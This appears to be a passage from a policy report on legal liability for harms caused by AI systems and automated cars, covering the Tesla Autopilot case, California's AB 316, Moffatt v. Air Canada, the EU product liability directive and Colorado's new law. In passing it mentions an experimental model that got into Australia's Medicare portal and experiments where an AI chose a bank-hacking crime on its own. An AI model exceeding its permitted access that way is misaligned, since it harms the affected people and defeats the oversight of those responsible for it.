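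McGee is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone either. Operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas he took his eyes off the road. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups, says he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs answer that Tesla's design and marketing encouraged this kind of inattention. If so, McGee and Tesla could both deserve a good deal of blame.

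In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

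That argument depends on a share of fault measuring how badly a company behaved, but the share only compares the parties. A company can behave recklessly and still receive only a third of the fault if the other party was more reckless or closer to the harm. Punitive damages depend on the company's own conduct. The plaintiffs had presented evidence that Tesla overstated what Autopilot could do, and they suggested that it had deleted data from the crash. More relevantly, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met industry standards. It also argues that an award almost five times the compensation is unconstitutionally large.

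The appeal is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the judges cancel only the punitive damages, Tesla will still owe $42.6 million for its third of the fault.

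## Rules that decide in advance who must answer

The Miami jury in the Tesla case had to decide after the crash how to divide fault between the driver and the company. Lawmakers can settle part of that question beforehand by making rules. People may still blame an AI system that seems to choose for itself or to have a mind, but those rules can keep that blame from changing who owes the victim an explanation or money.

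### No pleading that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. The legislature passed this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316).

Such a plea might persuade a jury, because participants in the bank-hacking experiments blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the crime on its own.

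Real cases that the law would have changed are harder to find. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that legislative staff knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Their only example of an attempt comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

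In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, described this as suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The staff analysis quotes a BBC report that attributes those words to the airline. The airline's argument would also have excused it for information from its human staff, so the case is a poor example of a company blaming an autonomous machine.

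Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, so blame did not shift to the victim. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. However, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an airline that had taken such care might have won. A small-claims ruling also does not bind other courts.

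AB 316 has the same limit. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. Lawmakers clarified in September 2025 that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that without this clarification, courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

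The objection was reasonable, but the amendment still lets defendants blame users and victims. In the mock-jury case about deleted records, Z Inc. could not argue that its AI acted alone, but it could argue that the restaurant owner gave the system a careless instruction or that the shop should have made backups.

### Answering for software as for staff

An employer generally has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer hired and trained that employee well. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that some legal scholars have compared AI deployers with employers. Under a rule based on that comparison, Air Canada would have owed the refund no matter how carefully it had tested its chatbot. Neither AB 316 nor Colorado's new law imposes such a rule.

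Meier and colleagues found that people respond to a broken norm in much the same way whether a human or a machine broke it, which gives some support to comparing a machine to an employee. An employer-style rule would let a court treat the machine's error as it treats an employee's and make the deployer pay, so jurors would not have to decide who bears the machine's share of the blame.

Employers are liable for an employee's mistake only if the employee did something wrong, and software cannot be careless, so a court applying this rule to software would need a different test. It could ask whether a careful person doing the same job would have made the same mistake. That test is easy to apply to a chatbot that misstates a refund policy but harder to apply to a program that reads scans. Suppose the program finds 95 of every 100 tumours and radiologists find 90, but the program misses one that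 any radiologist would have seen. If the court looks only at that scan, the hospital pays for the miss and gets no credit for the five more tumours the program finds in every 100. Some hospitals might then keep the less accurate method.

Deployers could also object that they have less control over software than over staff. A small clinic can question and retrain a nurse, but it can't inspect a model it rents from a large developer. And if the clinic can't pay, the rule doesn't help the patient unless the patient can also sue the developer.

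### Product liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union has put more of the burden on developers. Its *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products without proof that they were careless, on the grounds that this is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Software now counts as a product, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

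National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and the new rules cover products marketed from that date onwards. The original text covered products marketed after 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this to "after 8 December".

A victim has to prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The victim doesn't have to find out what the developer knew or how many tests it ran, which people often still dispute after a long investigation. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable too, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). This helps victims who can't tell which of several companies made a decision, because a brand name is easy to find.

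Under the directive, a company also owes the victim full compensation when a third party's carelessness contributed to the harm, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount. The company therefore owes the same amount even if jurors would have shifted some blame from the AI to a user who isn't the victim.

The directive covers harm to people and some of their property, but its main gap is that it excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses the bank's AI agent causes. The directive would not have given Moffatt a refund or paid the Lokken family's nursing-home bills. Of the four harms in the mock-jury study, the directive clearly covers only the man's kidney damage.

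People can also disagree about what counts as "defective". Cedar, the hypothetical developer that tested its scan-reading program properly, could argue that a program which misses one tumour in 10,000 scans is as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a court disagreed, Cedar's careful testing would not be a defence. Under the directive, developers are not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a test on more scans could have revealed the problem with scars.

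The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 the centrist groups that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Jahangir (2026) adds in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that part of the debate concerns systems that cause harm during testing. Rules for marketed products would probably not cover an experimental model like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

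### Colorado's division between developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) deals directly with how fault is divided between two companies. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters, and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

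When someone sues over such a decision under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. For example, if a developer sells a program to rank job applicants and it ranks women lower, the developer can share the fault. But the developer of scheduling software is not liable if an employer uses it to choose whom to dismiss.

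Participants in Lima and colleagues' study drew a similar line between how a developer designs a system and how a hospital uses it. The law also blocks the most direct way of shifting blame to the victim, because it gives courts no new power to assign a share of the blame to the person who suffered discrimination. A powerful company also cannot use a contract to make its trading partner pay for the company's own discrimination, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

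The victim can still lose money if one company is insolvent, because the law creates no new joint and several liability. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 60 per cent at fault and the deployer 40 per cent. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim may collect only $40,000, unless existing law makes the deployer pay the rest. The law also contains no method for choosing those percentages, and mock jurors were much better at ranking the parties than at agreeing on amounts.

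The law covers less than its list of decisions suggests. The fault rule applies only to discrimination. Lawmakers dropped the 2024 law's general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, and gave individuals no new right to sue. Many insurers count as complying if they are subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms. Organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, including health insurers, are exempt from most of the other duties, as are their contractors. The law would therefore do little for a Colorado family in the Lokkens' position.

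The table applies three of the rules to different harms, assuming that the victim can prove the facts.

| Harm | Employer-style liability | EU product liability | Colorado's division of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline chatbot promises a refund that does not exist | The airline pays | Does not apply, since the loss is only money | Does not apply |
| An AI diet damages a user's kidneys | The deployer pays if a careful adviser would not have recommended the diet | The developer pays if the product is defective | Does not apply |
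| A hiring program ranks women lower | The employer pays | Does not apply | The court divides fault between the two companies |
| An insurer ends nursing care because of a forecast | The insurer pays if a careful reviewer would have continued the care | Does not cover the nursing-home bills | Applies only if the decision was discriminatory |

### Names, records and explanations

All these rules work better if victims can find out what happened. Brookings recommends that laws name the organisation that sets a system's purpose and thresholds and decides how to use its output. Lawmakers would reserve the verb "decide" for people and institutions. They would name the contractor that runs the face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of writing that "AI verifies identity".

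Naming a company may not change blame much, since participants in the tax-evasion experiment still blamed Fincorp heavily when its structure was complicated. But a victim needs the company's name to complain or sue. The Colorado bill, as the General Assembly first considered it, let a person who had been refused a job or loan ask for the system's name, version and developer.

Records matter more because they can show who made each choice, which the parties to the nH Predict case still dispute. Colorado will require developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, but the examples in the bill as introduced were mostly about the software, such as version numbers and change logs. Those would not show that a manager had told nurses to keep stays within 1 per cent of a forecast. To settle that kind of dispute, a company would have to record what the system recommended, what the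 reviewer saw and changed, who set the targets and who approved any exception. For an AI agent like Kiro, it would also have to record who granted each permission.

In Colorado, deployers of automated decision systems will have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the system's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Lima and colleagues' experiments suggest that a description alone will not make people hold companies more responsible, because a short one may not reveal a fault. It can still help someone correct false data or ask for a review. The delay is a problem when the harm starts at once, since a family in the Lokkens' position could have paid for about a month of care before the description arrived.

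Colorado's draft rules would make deployers name the sources of their data, including individual data brokers and social media companies. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that companies often can't trace data through several suppliers, and that releasing a system's scores could help fraudsters work out how it operates. The objection about scores has some force for fraud detection, but less for a record of who approved a decision, which a company can create without revealing how its model works.

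### Limits on humanlike presentation

Brookings also suggests fewer humanlike features in areas such as mental health, employment and public benefits. The evidence that this would keep companies from escaping blame is weak. In experiments where people rated the AI's and the company's blame separately, the company's blame did not clearly fall when the AI seemed more humanlike, and the experiments on wording found no reliable effect.

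Brookings argues more convincingly that realistic voices, names and personalities can lead people to trust a system too much or reveal too much to it. Lawmakers could restrict those features for that reason, without assuming that the features protect the company from blame. Plain verbs in statutes are also worthwhile because they take little effort and make duties clearer. A ban on humanlike chatbots would have greater drawbacks, since some users find them easier to use, and it would do little about companies that already use plain, mechanical language.

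### What a human supervisor needs

Many rules rely on a human supervisor to catch the system's mistakes. The manual-mode experiments found that people blame a supervisor even when that person could have stepped in only in theory, so these rules can make responsibility less fair. A law that requires a nominal supervisor can therefore create a moral crumple zone.

California's new rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, include a test for whether a human reviewer is really involved. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The Colorado bill as introduced was more detailed. It required reviewers to be trained, to consider the primary evidence, such as a patient's medical notes, and to know the system's intended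 use, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. It also barred them from simply defaulting to the system's answer.

Neither list mentions time, which can decide whether the other requirements mean anything. Suppose a nurse needs 20 minutes to read a patient's file properly and has seven hours a day for reviews:

files the nurse can read = 420 minutes / 20 minutes = 21

time per file with 60 files = 420 minutes / 60 = 7 minutes

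An insurer that assigns a nurse 60 files a day makes proper review impossible, whatever authority the nurse has. A driver has far less time. At 62 miles per hour, a car travels about 140 metres while a driver who needs five seconds takes over, so an alarm 50 metres before an obstacle comes too late for that driver to take control.

Supervisors also need to be able to use their authority when their employer disagrees. If the company in the nH Predict case punished reviewers who departed from the forecast, as the plaintiffs allege, those reviewers had only formal authority. A supervisor needs enough time to understand the case, the evidence that matters most to it, knowledge of how the system tends to fail, and the power to stop or change the decision without being punished. When any of these is missing, a court or employer should first consider whether whoever designed the job is responsible.

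A company's own data can help to show whether its reviewers really decide. Colorado's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 presume that a system materially influenced a decision if a person reviewed its output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argues that this penalises accuracy, since a good reviewer and a good system will often agree. For a single case, the argument is right. Suppose an independent reviewer agrees with the system 90 per cent of the time, while one who only copies it always agrees. One matching decision is then only slightly more likely from the copier. Twenty in a row are more revealing:

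chance of 20 matches from an independent reviewer = 0.9^20 ≈ 12 per cent

chance of 20 matches from a copier = 100 per cent

Regulators would therefore learn more from a reviewer's pattern of disagreements than from any one decision. The draft lets companies rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. This makes the presumption less harsh than the objection suggests, as long as the company kept records.

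The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has the opposite complaint, that many of the draft rules will let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. California's rules give some grounds for this concern because they apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can escape them by adding a reviewer who passes the three-part test. If officials check only job descriptions and training certificates, companies will have a reason to hire supervisors who can do little except take the blame. Colorado's right to human review also applies only as far as review is "commercially reasonable", which could leave out the cases where a proper review would take longest.

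### The case against making developers pay for everything

Some harms are mostly the user's doing. When Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank, participants blamed him heavily despite the developer's negligence. If developers always paid all the damages, users would have less reason to be careful. Under existing law, as Killoran and Park describe it, product liability applies to developers, negligence to the organisations that deploy their systems, and contributory negligence to users. A rule can make a developer pay the victim first and then let it recover part of the money from a careless user. Colorado's limit to intended uses protects the developer more fully, but it could be too generous to a developer that knows customers routinely misuse its product and does nothing.

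Small firms have a different complaint, because a single large judgment can close them and documentation costs weigh more heavily on a firm with ten employees than on one with ten thousand. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law has no exemption for them. California's rules exempt companies that fall below three thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue. But exempting small firms from liability would leave victims to pay for the harm, and large companies might route risky products through small ones.

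Business groups also warn that these rules will discourage innovation. A Green member of the European Parliament answered that warning, in Stanciuc's report, by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The warning is hard to assess without figures, and Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of compliance costs. Crenshaw also asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. That request is fair, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the rules, the same day the law takes effect. The state has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

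The reply works for products that do more harm than good, but a useful product can also harm someone. Cedar's program shows what liability might cost, and how insurance could spread it. Suppose the law required $1 million in compensation for each missed tumour. The program misses one tumour in 10,000 scans, so the expected cost is:

$1,000,000 / 10,000 = $100 per scan

An insurer would not know that rate. Cedar found no misses in its test of 5,000 scans, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, so a cautious insurer might charge up to $600 per scan to cover the risk. If Cedar tested 50,000 scans and found five misses, the upper limit would fall to about 2.1 in 10,000, or $210 per scan. Liability would therefore give Cedar a financial reason to test more, even though nobody had accused it of carelessness.

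But if hospitals would not pay the extra $100, patients could lose a program that finds tumours doctors miss. The developer would have to pay for all of the program's failures while receiving only part of the value of its successes. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting compensation to missed tumours that a competent doctor would have found, or by paying part of the cost with public money.

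A fully insured company may take less care unless its premium rises with its risk. Insurers have little history to use in pricing new kinds of failure, and they may refuse to cover some products. Colorado's law allows insurance but voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to its trading partner. This distinction makes sense if insurers inspect products and charge more for dangerous ones, whereas a weaker trading partner may have to accept whatever terms it is offered.

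Developers don't deserve blame for harms that no one could have prevented, but the victims may still need money. Strict liability lets a court order payment without finding that the developer behaved badly. A public or industry fund could pay even when there is no defect or the responsible company has gone bankrupt. Such payments don't satisfy people who want a culprit punished, as Danaher warns. They may also let a company pay quickly and keep its records private. A fund could prevent this by paying the victim's family at once while requiring the company to disclose what its system recommended and who acted on it.
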